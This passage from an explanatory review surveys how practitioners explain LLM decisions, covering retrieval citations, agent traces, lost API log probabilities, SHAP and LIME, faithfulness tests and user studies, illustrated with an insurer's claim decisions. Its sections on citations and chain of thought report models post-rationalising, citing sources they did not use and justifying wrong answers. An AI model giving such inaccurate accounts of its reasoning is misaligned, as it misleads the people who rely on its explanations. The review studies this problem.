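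The defence of chain of thought is also weak for a decision to accept or reject a letter. A classifier can make that decision without writing any text, and a chat model presumably can too. The chain of thought should be more dependable when the model has to work out a payment from a list of twenty damaged items with different ages and excesses, because an error in one line would usually change the total. It would lose that advantage if the model could do the whole calculation without writing it out.

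### Linking an answer to documents

A citation directs the reader to a document outside the model. In a typical system that answers from retrieved documents, it comes about as follows:

1. Software splits the insurer's policies into passages and computes a list of numbers for each, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. It does the same for the handler's question and selects the closest passages, perhaps five.
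3. It adds these passages to the prompt, each with a number, and instructs the model to cite them.
4. The model writes its answer and puts a passage number after each claim.
5. The interface turns each number into a link.

When a model cites passages by number, it generates the numbers as text, like the rest of the answer. It can give the wrong number or cite a passage that differs slightly from its claim. Other systems write the answer first and then search for a passage that matches each sentence, so the citation cannot be evidence of how the model arrived at the sentence.

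In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang tested whether citations support the claims attached to them. Human judges checked answers from four search products. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. These results are three years old, so they are a poor guide to current products. The distinction between the two measures still matters, because a system can score high on the second by citing very little.

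A model can cite a passage that supports its claim without having used that passage to produce the claim. Suppose the model writes that the policy excludes homes left empty for more than 60 days, and cites clause 14, which does contain this rule. The model might have used the clause, or it might have drawn the rule from its training data, because home insurance often has such a rule, and then found a clause to match. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), and found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful.

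To distinguish the two cases, an engineer can remove clause 14 from the prompt, or change its limit to 120 days, and run the model again. ContextCite automates the removal. Few handlers would run either test, and they may not need to, because they mainly want to know whether clause 14 supports the model's answer. They can check that by reading the clause, which makes citations easier to check than any of the other explanations covered so far, though someone still has to open the link.

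### Recording each step of a run

Many systems now make several model calls for one request and use tools such as searches and calculators in between; these systems are called agents. Any of these steps may have caused a wrong answer, so developers record them all. A trace is the record of one request, and each timed step in it is a span. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes an agent system in which engineers can use traces to find the step that led to a wrong answer, such as a tool call or the choice of which agent should handle the request.

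For the burst pipe, the insurer's trace might look like this:

| Span | Recorded input | Recorded output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model call | The policyholder's letter | A search for "empty home" in the policy |
| 2. Policy search | "empty home" | Clause 14: limit of 60 days |
| 3. Date calculator | 1 December and 15 March | 104 days |
| 4. Model call | The letter, clause 14 and "104 days" | "Reject" |

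The engineer finds the fault in span 2 of the table. The search returned an old version of the policy, while the policyholder's version has a limit of 120 days. To confirm that this caused the rejection, the engineer reruns span 4 several times with each version of the clause, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt. If the old clause leads to a rejection in all ten runs and the current one in none, the cause is clear, and the insurer can correct the decision and repair the search.

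This is a causal test much like activation patching, but the engineer swaps a document instead of an activation and needs no access to the model's weights. It also gives the policyholder a true and understandable reason. But it works only when the cause lies in what one step passes to the next. If every input to span 4 had been correct and the model had still rejected the claim, the trace would show where the error occurred but not why.

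More detailed logs do not necessarily solve this. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging tools commonly record inputs, outputs and running times, but less often record the agent's reasoning or the permissions that governed its actions. Some tools fill the gap by having a language model infer what the agent might have been thinking from its inputs and outputs. The review points out that this reasoning did not come from the agent, and an engineer who finds it in a log could easily mistake it for a record of the agent's reasoning. When a log does contain the agent's own chain of thought, that text has all the weaknesses the hint tests revealed.

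Traces can also break where one agent hands over to another. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* describes a system in which each agent writes its own log, so an engineer has to join several logs to follow a request.

### How developers debug these systems

The best evidence on whether developers use the model's explanations comes from Liang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Developer Information Needs for Software with Embedded Natural Language Prompts*. They interviewed 16 developers, watched eight (either new participants or former interviewees) change a prompt in their own projects, and surveyed 50, including the eight they had watched. Half of the interviewees and all eight people observed were graduate students, but the survey respondents averaged 12.5 years of professional experience.

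In the survey, 24% of respondents said they often or always used the model's explanations to debug, and 31% rarely or never did. 63% often reread the prompt to find the problem, and 81% often simply tried a fix. Respondents were also less interested in better tools for explanations (41%) than in better tools for any other debugging task. Of the eight people Liang and colleagues observed, one had told a model to explain its classifications of financial data. Another read a game-playing agent's reasoning in Langtrace, a tracing tool, and was the only one to use an external tool to see what input the model had received.

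None of the 72 tools that Liang and colleagues reviewed could identify which part of a prompt change had caused a new behaviour. Most developers did such debugging by hand, using printed prompts, spreadsheets and memory, and most of those who considered it frequent or useful wanted help with it.

Other studies of debugging are smaller. *XAgen* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) interviewed 12 people at one multinational company, including seven developers and two experts in other subjects. All 12 described a steep learning curve with existing interfaces and logs. One complained that agents carry on after a step has gone wrong, so the visible failure may come long after its cause. *DiLLS* (2026) interviewed eight people who build multi-agent systems, five of them PhD students. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) drew on five Microsoft employees, three of them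 research scientists. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025) drew on five practitioners who worked on products such as banking chatbots. These four studies and the interviews by Liang and colleagues cover 46 people in total, at least 13 of them students.

Several of these projects then built better ways to read logs. The XAgen tool draws a run as a flowchart and has a language model judge each step and give its reasons. Eight people preferred it to raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial tracing product, but the study did not measure whether they found more errors. Some participants copied the judge's reasons into their prompts, and one called its feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". The judge's reasons are also generated text, and nobody tested their faithfulness. In a 12-person test of *AgentStepper* (2026), which lets developers pause an agent and change its steps, average frustration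 fell from 5.4 to 2.4 out of 7.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of agents in use, suggests that companies mostly judge agents by their output. It draws on 20 case studies and a survey of 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in production or pilot use. Of the 31 who answered a question about evaluation, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge. 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs are easier to trace, and a person who approves each result may feel less need for an explanation. But people cannot always tell whether a result is right. One team in the study, whose agents help clinicians obtain approval from insurers, learned of errors only through delayed approvals or financial losses.

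### A shared subject and little trust

Users and researchers now work with the same kind of explanation, since written explanations are also the most common method in language-processing papers that use LLMs. The two groups disagree over whether to believe them. Calderon and Reichart call the rapid adoption of written explanations outside their field "concerning", and want researchers to establish whether these can replace older and better-studied methods.

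The developers in the survey by Liang and colleagues seem to share some of this caution, since more of them reread the prompt than rely on the model's reasons. Academics in other fields, where written explanations are most common, may be less used to seeing a model justify a wrong answer. Run logs, by contrast, can help engineers find and confirm real causes, but counts of explainability methods seldom include them, so surveys like the one by Moshkovitz and colleagues may miss much of what companies do to find out why a system failed.

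## Access, cost and software

The most practical explanation for the gap is that people use the methods they can run. Anyone with access to a chat model can ask it for its reasons, but training a probe on its activations requires the model's weights. If access is the main cause, we would expect people who have the weights to use the methods that require them.

### What each method needs

The table below groups methods by what the user has to obtain from the model. Calderon and Reichart instead divide them into model-specific and model-agnostic methods, a division too coarse to show what an API customer can run. For example, they class written explanations as model-specific, although any customer can request one.

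| Method | What it needs | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model on the company's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Outputs | Yes, but the provider may hide or summarise the reasoning | Yes |
| Citations and run logs | Outputs and the company's own records | Yes | Yes |
| LIME and SHAP | Outputs, preferably with probabilities | Yes, but with many more runs if there are no probabilities | Yes |
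| ContextCite | Token probabilities | Only on some models, mostly older ones | Yes |
| Gradient saliency | Gradients | No | Yes |
| Probes | Activations and labelled examples | No | Yes |
| Circuit analysis | Activations, and a way to change them | No | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoders | Activations and an SAE trained on that model | No | Yes, if somebody has trained one |

A company that uses a closed model can still run a small open-weight model alongside it and probe the small model, as Rakuten does. The probe can find a phone number in a message because both models process the same message. An insurer could not use the probe to learn why the closed model rejected a letter, because the small model had no part in that decision.

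### Providers have withdrawn token probabilities

Token probabilities used to be the only internal information that API customers could often get. Google added them to Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud platform in July 2025. Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* that "The model's reasoning is no longer a black box." That was an exaggeration, because a probability of 0.91 for "reject" shows how likely the model was to choose that word but not why.

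Google later stopped returning log probabilities from some Gemini models. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. The reply was that this was working as intended ("WAI") and that 3.X models no longer return them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user wrote that log probabilities had worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 until that day, and another wrote that they had just stopped working on 2.5 too. The reply about 3.X models predates the October release of the newest model, Gemini 4 Argon (Google, 2026), so it does not establish whether that model returns log probabilities.

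OpenAI has made the same change. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not support log probabilities. OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6.2*, tells developers to omit them from requests to GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. Access to log probabilities was already unreliable in older models. In tests that users posted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 returned the probability of the chosen token, but most failed when the user asked for two or more alternatives.

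Anthropic offers an interface that lets developers run code written for OpenAI's models on Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists log probabilities among the fields that this interface ignores. A script that requests them would run without an error but find the field empty.

Without these probabilities, an engineer can estimate the chance of a rejection only by running the model many times and counting. The standard error of such an estimate after n runs is

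SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Suppose the model rejects the burst-pipe letter with probability 0.91, and with probability 0.85 once the word "empty" is removed. The engineer needs about 233 runs of each version, or 466 calls to score one word, for the difference of 0.06 to be twice its standard error. If token probabilities were available and the model answered directly, two calls would be enough. Larger effects take far fewer runs to detect. If removing the word lowered the probability to 0.30, ten runs of each version would probably be enough.

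Losing access to token probabilities matters less for models that reason before they answer, because the probabilities describe only the final choice, after one chain of thought that may already have determined the answer. Repeated runs also capture the variation between chains of thought, which is closer to what the insurer wants to know.

Customers have also lost a way to reduce random variation. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model nearly always picks the most likely one. GPT-6 Astra does not accept custom temperatures, and Claude models from version 4.7 return an error for any value below 1. If a model replies differently to an altered letter, part of the difference may therefore be due to chance.

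### Hidden reasoning

The model's reasoning is also harder to inspect through an API. Anthropic omits it from the OpenAI-compatible interface, and its own interface can return a summary. OpenAI describes encrypted reasoning items that some customers' applications pass back to the model with the next request. If the reasoning arrives encrypted or as a summary, a customer cannot test whether a step matters by editing it, for example by changing "104 days" to "14 days". The edit is possible only if the model writes the calculation in its visible reply, so these tests are less widely usable on closed models than they first appear.

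GPT-6.2 complicates debugging by replaying a run. When a developer edits an earlier part of a conversation, the interface drops the model's reasoning from it, which OpenAI warns can make answers worse. If the insurer's engineer replaces the old policy clause halfway through a conversation and the decision changes, the cause could be the new clause or the missing reasoning. Starting a new conversation for each version avoids this problem.

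### What open weights make possible

A company that downloads a model's weights can run every method in the table, except sparse autoencoders if nobody has trained one for that model. Hardware is then the main limit. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card. A model with 685 billion parameters takes up 1,370 gigabytes, which requires at least 18 cards with 80 gigabytes each, not counting memory for activations and gradients. Compressed versions of a model need less memory.

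Many companies use open-weight models through a hosting service rather than running them themselves. They usually get only outputs, so their options for explaining the model are much the same as those of a closed model's customers. Open weights have removed the access barrier mainly for teams that run small models or own a lot of hardware.

### What an explanation costs

In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, ten of the 34 users of explanation methods (29.4%) had trouble with the computing resources or data they needed. The question combined the two, so some of the ten may have had trouble only with data.

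Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees complained about memory use and delays. The researchers also report that the usual methods become infeasible on large language models, which now seems too strong a claim for short texts. In September 2026, OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest model in that release, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. The more capable GPT-6.1 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The table shows the cost of LIME or SHAP with a thousand runs per letter, each using a 2,000-token prompt and a 200-token reply.

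| What the insurer explains | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| One letter | $0.30 | $6 |
| 200 disputed letters | $60 | $1,200 |
| All 10,000 letters | $3,000 | $60,000 |

Any reasoning the model generates before its reply would add to these amounts, but OpenAI charges 40% less for GPT-6 Luna if the customer can wait up to eight hours, which is quick enough for a complaint by post. The insurer could easily afford to explain the disputed letters, even if explaining every letter with the better model would be hard to justify.

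Computing requirements do not explain why practitioners prefer SHAP either, since gradient methods and probes both need less computation. The larger expense with a probe is probably the staff time needed to label examples and check the results, work that must be repeated for each new property. SHAP can be applied to a new classifier without this work.

### Why people chose their methods

Moshkovitz and colleagues asked respondents why they had picked a particular method, and allowed several answers. Of the 34 users, 52.9% said it was easy to implement or well documented, and 47.1% said it was popular. Only 29.4% said rigorous research and testing supported it, and 23.5% mentioned a user-friendly interface for the people receiving the explanations.

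The nine respondents who used only readable models answered differently. Six cited rigorous research and five cited ease of implementation. The group is very small, but its answers suggest that people who choose post-hoc methods may have had less evidence to go on, and are not simply indifferent to it.

A method's popularity can sustain itself. When data scientists pick SHAP because their colleagues use it, the next person choosing a method finds more colleagues using SHAP, more worked examples online and more reviewers who recognise its charts. To overcome this advantage, a newer method would have to be clearly and demonstrably better.

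The obstacles were mostly about fitting a method into a project:

| Obstacle | Share of the 34 users |
|---|---|
| Integrating the method into existing workflows or systems | 38.2% |
| Computing resources or data | 29.4% |
| Choosing the method's parameters | 26.5% |
| Choosing a method | 23.5% |
| Finding an easy off-the-shelf implementation | 11.8% |

Some methods may still lack good software, despite the low figure for finding it. Everyone in this group had already used some explanation method, so the figure leaves out people who searched for a tool and gave up. Those who wanted word scores would also have found software more easily than those who wanted to trace a circuit. Checking the quality of explanations and making them understandable to end users were more common obstacles than any in the table, at 44.1% each, and better access or cheaper computing would not solve either.

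The survey does not show which integration problems respondents had in mind. An insurer's claims system, for example, might have a field for the decision but none for the scores for 500 individual words. Somebody would also have to decide who sees the scores, how long to store them and what a claims handler should do if they look wrong.

### Software for explaining models

Calderon and Reichart suggest that people outside language-processing research likely choose SHAP and LIME because the software is "user-friendly and easy-to-apply", though they did not test this. It is plausible because both packages require little from the model. The user supplies a function that takes a text and returns a number for each label, and the package computes the explanation. LIME, which dates from 2016, can therefore explain a classifier built ten years later.

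The SHAP package computes SHAP values and also draws charts of them. Calderon and Reichart consider a SHAP chart an explanation if it comes with guidance on how to read it, but they don't consider the values alone to be one. A team that trains a probe gets a score and has to design the presentation itself.

The main research libraries suit different tasks:

| Library | Main purpose | What it needs |
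|---|---|---|
| LIME | Explaining classifiers of text, tables or images | Probabilities for each label |
| SHAP | Explaining models of many kinds, including text generators | Outputs as numbers |
| Captum | Attribution for models built in PyTorch, a common toolkit for neural networks | Usually weights |
| Inseq | Attribution for generated text | Weights |
| TransformerLens | Reading and changing a language model's activations | Weights, in a supported model design |
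| nnsight | Reading and changing activations in PyTorch models | Weights, or a research service that hosts the model and exposes its activations |
| SAELens | Training and analysing sparse autoencoders | Activations |

Libraries that access a model's internals are harder to maintain because their developers have to keep up with changes in model design. SHAP and LIME can treat a new model like any other function.

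Download counts are hard to interpret as a measure of which of these libraries people use. Automated systems may install a package again each time they test a program, and many people install SHAP to explain predictions made from tables of numbers. Even if SHAP had far more downloads than TransformerLens, that would be weak evidence of how companies explain language models.

Some of the experts interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues said that developers had stopped maintaining certain libraries, which made the methods harder to apply. The paper does not name the libraries or count the complaints, so it is unclear whether the problem affects SHAP and LIME or mainly less popular tools. The experts wanted better-maintained software that also covers text generation, and an open platform for sharing explanation methods, datasets and evaluation measures, much as Hugging Face lets people share models.

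Another complaint was that explanations are worse for text in languages other than English. Dhaini and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of large, high-quality datasets in those languages, which affects the models as much as the explanation tools. A German insurer could also find that a model splits a long word such as "Leitungswasserschaden" (damage from a water pipe) into several tokens. A tool that scores each token separately would then give the handler fragments to interpret. Adding up the scores for each word is simple, but someone has to notice that it is needed.

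Cloud providers began offering word-score methods before ChatGPT, when most of the models that companies wanted to explain returned a label or a number. Google's Explainable AI service launched in 2019 with Integrated Gradients and an approximation of Shapley values, and Amazon's SageMaker Clarify followed in 2020 with SHAP. Teams that already trained their classifiers on one of these platforms could get scores without looking for a separate library.

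### People who have the weights

Access partly explains which methods practitioners use. A company that sends its letters to GPT-6.2 cannot compute gradients or train a probe on the model, but it can get a written explanation with one extra request. This fits the rapid growth of written explanations in papers that use LLMs.

Some people who have a model's weights also avoid research methods, so lack of access cannot be the only reason these methods go unused. Six of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed had used gradient-based methods. Anyone who can compute gradients can also save activations, so these six had the access needed to train a probe, but none is reported to have done so. Sparse autoencoders were still new at the time, but probes had been around for years.

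Among the papers Calderon and Reichart counted that did not use LLMs, many of the models were of the BERT type, which anyone can download. Researchers inside and outside language processing could obtain the same models, but mechanistic interpretability made up about four times as large a share of these papers in language processing as in other fields. Differences in researchers' skills and questions seem to explain this gap better than differences in access.

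Dhaini and colleagues depart from most research by arguing that many tasks do not need a large language model, and that a smaller model built for the task would let a company keep using established explanation methods. This is reasonable advice for an insurer that only has to sort letters into "accept" and "reject". It also means some teams with full access may have good reasons to stay with SHAP.

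Evidence that open-weight models have changed practice is limited to a few cases. The clearest is Rakuten's filter, which could not have been built with a closed model alone. The work in finance is still at the research stage. No survey has compared teams that run open-weight models with teams that use closed ones.

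## How explanations are checked and whether they help people

Even with full access to a model and good software, an engineer may not know whether an explanation is right. The insurer can check its classifier's decisions against past staff decisions, but it has no record of the true reasons for the classifier's outputs. Some of the experts Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted datasets in which people mark the words that justify each label. These marks would show which words people consider relevant, so they could be used to test an explanation's plausibility but not its faithfulness.

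Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, mostly by changing the text or the model and measuring what happens.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two common tests work on the words that an explanation ranks highest. Suppose a classifier gives a letter a 0.90 probability of rejection, and SHAP picks out five words. The engineer deletes those five, and the probability falls to 0.35. The engineer then runs the model on the five words alone and gets 0.80. The scores are

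comprehensiveness = p(full text) − p(text without the top words) = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = p(full text) − p(top words alone) = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means that the output depended on those words. Sufficiency scores are better when they are low, since a score of 0.10 means that the five words alone almost reproduce the original output. Both scores depend on how many words the engineer counts as "top". Repeating the test with five random words also helps, because deleting any five words from a short letter may change the output.

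The two tests can rank methods differently. In this invented comparison, LIME picks a different five words from the same letter:

| Method | Probability without its top words | Probability with only its top words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| LIME | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

LIME wins on comprehensiveness and SHAP on sufficiency. A paper that reported only one of the tests could call either method more faithful.

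An accurate explanation can also fail one of the tests because of how the model works. Suppose the letter mentions both an empty flat and an unpaid premium, and either is enough for rejection. If the explanation names only the empty flat, the probability of rejection might be 0.88 both when those words are deleted and when only those words are kept, giving a comprehensiveness and a sufficiency of 0.02. The words then appear irrelevant on the first test but a nearly perfect explanation on the second. The reverse happens if the model rejects only when two facts occur together. Deleting one of them then lowers the probability a lot, but keeping only that one also leaves it low.

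Both tests also give the model text with words removed, which is a known weakness of LIME and SHAP. The tests therefore favor methods that score words by removing them.

Retraining avoids part of this problem. The engineer removes the top-ranked words from all the training letters, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far its accuracy falls. The new model was trained on text with gaps, but it is not the model that the insurer runs. Moshkovitz and colleagues list retraining, word removal and the randomisation checks described earlier as tests of different properties, so an explanation method can pass one and fail another. According to Lyu and colleagues, researchers typically use only one test, sometimes one with doubtful assumptions.

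An engineer could get a clearer answer by planting a cause. The engineer would train a copy of the classifier on letters in which an invented reference number always accompanies rejection. If the copy comes to rely on that number, a good method should give it a high score. The engineer knows the right answer in this test, but the test only shows that the method can find a cause of that kind.

### When methods disagree

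Many people check an explanation by running a second method and seeing whether the two agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP daily. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. The interviewees came from explainability groups and mailing lists at three US technology and finance companies, so they probably compare methods more than most data scientists do.

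Nearly all of them (24) thought that the scores themselves were not comparable, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They looked instead at which features came out on top, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into measures. Suppose the two methods rank the words of the insurance letter like this:

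| Rank | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | empty | December |
| 2 | December | empty |
| 3 | flat | flat |
| 4 | pipe | March |

Three of the four words appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 0.75. Only "flat" has the same position in both, so rank agreement is 0.25.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on a recurrent network that sorts news sentences by topic. They looked at the 11 words each method ranked highest, about a quarter of an average sentence. For most pairs of methods, rank agreement was below 0.1, which means that on average the two methods put about one of the 11 words, or fewer, in the same position. Two random rankings of 44 words would score about 0.02. Some gradient methods agreed more on which words were in the top 11, regardless of order. Plain gradients and gradient-times-input had a feature agreement of 0.61, compared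 with 0.25 for random rankings.

Rank agreement is a strict measure. If one method puts an extra word at the top but otherwise gives the same order as another, every other word moves down a place and rank agreement drops to zero, even though ten of the 11 words are the same. Less strict measures showed slightly less disagreement. Disagreement was worse for text than for tables of data. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole regions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but the scores from two gradient methods that scored single pixels were unrelated (0.001). That might be another reason to score sentences instead of words, although the study did not test sentences.

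LIME and SHAP can give different answers that are both correct by their own definitions, as in the "not good" example. But a claims handler who sees both still has to decide which answer to act on.

Krishna and colleagues studied how people choose between conflicting explanations by showing 25 participants, 13 from academia and 12 from industry, five pairs of them for a model trained on the COMPAS data about defendants. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered and gradient-times-input 7%. Their common reasons, none of which involved checking the explanation against the model, were that a method had better theory behind it or was newer (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

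Fourteen participants had also encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven of them relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to resolve the disagreements. The paper's introduction describes these 12 people as 86% of the study's participants, but they are 86% of the 14 who had encountered disagreements.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more. Agreement would spare users, such as claims handlers, some confusion, but it would not show that the explanations are right, because two methods can share the same fault.

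### What papers test and what users check

Faithfulness tests are common in research. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the explainability papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR claimed to include one, but only 11% claimed a user study. At ACL 2025 the figures were 55.4% and 19.6%, though the second probably represents just 11 papers. The count excludes conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, and it covers only what papers claim, so a paper with one weak test counts as much as a paper with five good ones.

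The 34 users of explanation methods in the same group's survey described how they had checked whether their explanations were correct. They could give several answers:

| Check | Share of the 34 users |
|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not evaluate correctness | 23.5% |

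The most popular check largely tests whether an explanation seems plausible to an expert. If a faithful explanation showed that the insurer's model relied on spelling mistakes, an insurance expert might dismiss the explanation as wrong, even though the fault lay in the model. The same expert would approve an unfaithful explanation that cited the empty flat. Of the eight people who did not evaluate correctness, five made the same mistake without an expert, assuming their explanations were correct because they matched expectations.

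When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of explanations. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that practitioners ignore the existing metrics because nobody has shown that these matter for their work. They may well be right, but the survey did not ask why people avoided metrics, and most respondents were academics. The conflicts between tests would be enough to put off engineers who had read about them, and others might not know the metrics exist.

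User studies are about as rare among the survey's users (11.8%) as in the main sample of papers (11%). Researchers and users measure faithfulness at different rates, but both rarely test whether explanations help people.

### Insufficient but helpful

Two findings about satisfaction seem to conflict. In interviews by Dhaini and colleagues, 73% of participants said their explanation methods were not sufficient, but in a survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76.5% of users said theirs had helped significantly or moderately.

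The survey and interviews seem to conflict mostly because they asked different questions, and a method can help users but still fall short of their goals. If only the respondents who chose "helped significantly" would have called their method sufficient, that would be 44% of the 34 survey respondents and 27% of the 15 interviewees. With so few people, the difference could easily be chance.

The goals differed too. Thirteen of the 15 interviewees gave justifying the model's outputs, often to clients or users, as a motive. In the survey, the most common goals were understanding patterns in data and enhancing trust (58.8% each), followed by debugging (52.9%). A doubtful explanation can still help an engineer who is debugging, because the engineer can test it by changing the letter, but a claims handler who has to justify a rejection needs the explanation to be true.

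The survey may also have attracted satisfied users, and both results report opinions. Experiments have found that people's opinions of an explanation can be a poor guide to how well they use it.

### Data scientists reading SHAP charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists could use an explanation tool to find faults in a dataset and model. The model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The 11 participants were all from one large technology company. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which people can read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

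The researchers had built in six problems. For example, they had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average, so the charts showed a spike at that age. Any sign of confusion or suspicion counted as finding a problem, but participants found only about 2.5 of the six on average. Just four participants noticed that something was wrong with age 38. One participant saw the spike and was unsure of the reason for it, but decided that it made sense.

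The average of 2.5 problems found overstates how well participants read the charts, because two of the six problems didn't require spotting an oddity in a chart. Ten people doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified examples were too few to show how to improve the model. Participants found the other four problems in 11 of 44 chances, or 25%. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

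A follow-up survey of 197 data scientists used the same data and tools. About half saw normal charts. For the others, Kaur and colleagues had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. The main results were:

- Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in explanations of single predictions, and 54.6% did not understand it at all.
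- People who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as no less ready for deployment.
- GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found them less demanding.
- People with more experience of machine learning gave lower deployment ratings.

The second result shows that the participants noticed something wrong with the charts. On average, this did not change what they would do. One person who saw rearranged SHAP charts wrote that the result "makes actual sense".

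Every participant had a tool, so the study cannot show whether people do better or worse with SHAP than without it. The score axis may also matter less for text, where users usually see shaded words. But several participants trusted the tools because they were public and widely used, which could happen with any popular method.

### Consumers judging credit decisions

*Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, reports a much larger experiment that tested explanations on the people whom decisions affect. The researchers recruited 8,860 UK adults online. Each participant saw five invented credit applications, chose whether to accept or challenge an algorithm's decision on each, and was paid for every correct answer. Two of the decisions were right. The other three were wrong rejections caused by incorrect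 data, too much weight on one fact, or the omission of relevant facts.

Participants saw one of four explanations, assigned at random. The control group saw a list of all the data available to the algorithm, with no information about how the algorithm used it. The second group saw which features the algorithm considered, how important each was and in which direction it counted, much like a simple SHAP chart. The third group saw a combination of the two, and the fourth saw the combination plus the exact decision rule. The table gives the control group's result and the difference from it, in percentage points, for the others:

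| Outcome | Control | Feature importance | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions judged correctly | 82% | −3 | −4 | −7 |
| Spotted incorrect data | 92% | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Spotted too much weight on one fact | 77% | −6 | −6 | −18 |
| Spotted omission of relevant facts | 51% | −11 | −15 | −20 |
| Identified the most important feature | 67% | +18 | +16 | +18 |
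| Found the information sufficient | 62% | +12 | +13 | +16 |
| Felt confident about challenging a decision | 72% | +6 | +4 | +4 |

People who learned more about the algorithm's logic became worse at spotting its faults. When shown the rule, only 31% challenged a rejection that ignored an income of £280,000, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They did understand the explanation, since they were much better than the control group at naming the most important feature.

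Belton and colleagues hypothesize that explaining the algorithm's logic leads people to check whether it followed its rule instead of whether the rule is sensible. This fits the results well. A policyholder who is told that the insurer excludes homes left empty for more than 60 days might likewise count the days and never ask whether the limit should apply to a flat under renovation.

Overall accuracy fell only because three of the five decisions were wrong. All four groups judged the two correct decisions about equally well, at over 90%. Presumably far fewer decisions are wrong in real lending, so the groups' averages would be closer together, but wrongly rejected applicants would be just as badly off. The experiment also had no group without any explanation, and a simple decision tree made the decisions. It therefore shows that one kind of explanation can be worse than another, not that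 explanations do harm in general.

The most useful result for evaluating explanations is that confidence and accuracy moved in opposite directions. If the Financial Conduct Authority had only asked people how confident they felt, it would have picked the wrong explanations.

### Less evidence for text

Both experiments and the disagreement study's test with people used tables of facts. For text, Lyu and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bansal and colleagues as evidence that users may trust a decision blindly because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. Several newer studies of text tools, including those of MExGen, FeatureSHAP and XAgen, mainly collected opinions. The credit experiment makes it hard to put much weight on such opinions.

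Moshkovitz and colleagues want studies to measure how well people do a task. They consider this especially important for generative models, whose explanations can sound coherent without reflecting what the model did. The insurer could run such a study by giving claims handlers letters with wrong decisions, some with highlighted words and some without, and counting the errors they catch. The study should also include letters with correct decisions, because the highlights might only make handlers more suspicious.

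User studies are rare partly because they take a lot of work. If handlers catch 70% of errors without highlights, each group must review about 290 wrong decisions for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 80%. That requires 15 handlers per group reviewing about 20 wrong decisions each, and somewhat more in practice because judgements by the same handler resemble each other. By contrast, a comprehensiveness score takes only one extra run of the model per letter.

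### Should evaluation come before new methods?

Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field has worked in the wrong order, developing methods before agreeing on what an explanation should achieve or how to test it. They want researchers to put less effort into ad hoc methods and more into definitions and evaluation, but they do not ask for a pause in developing methods.

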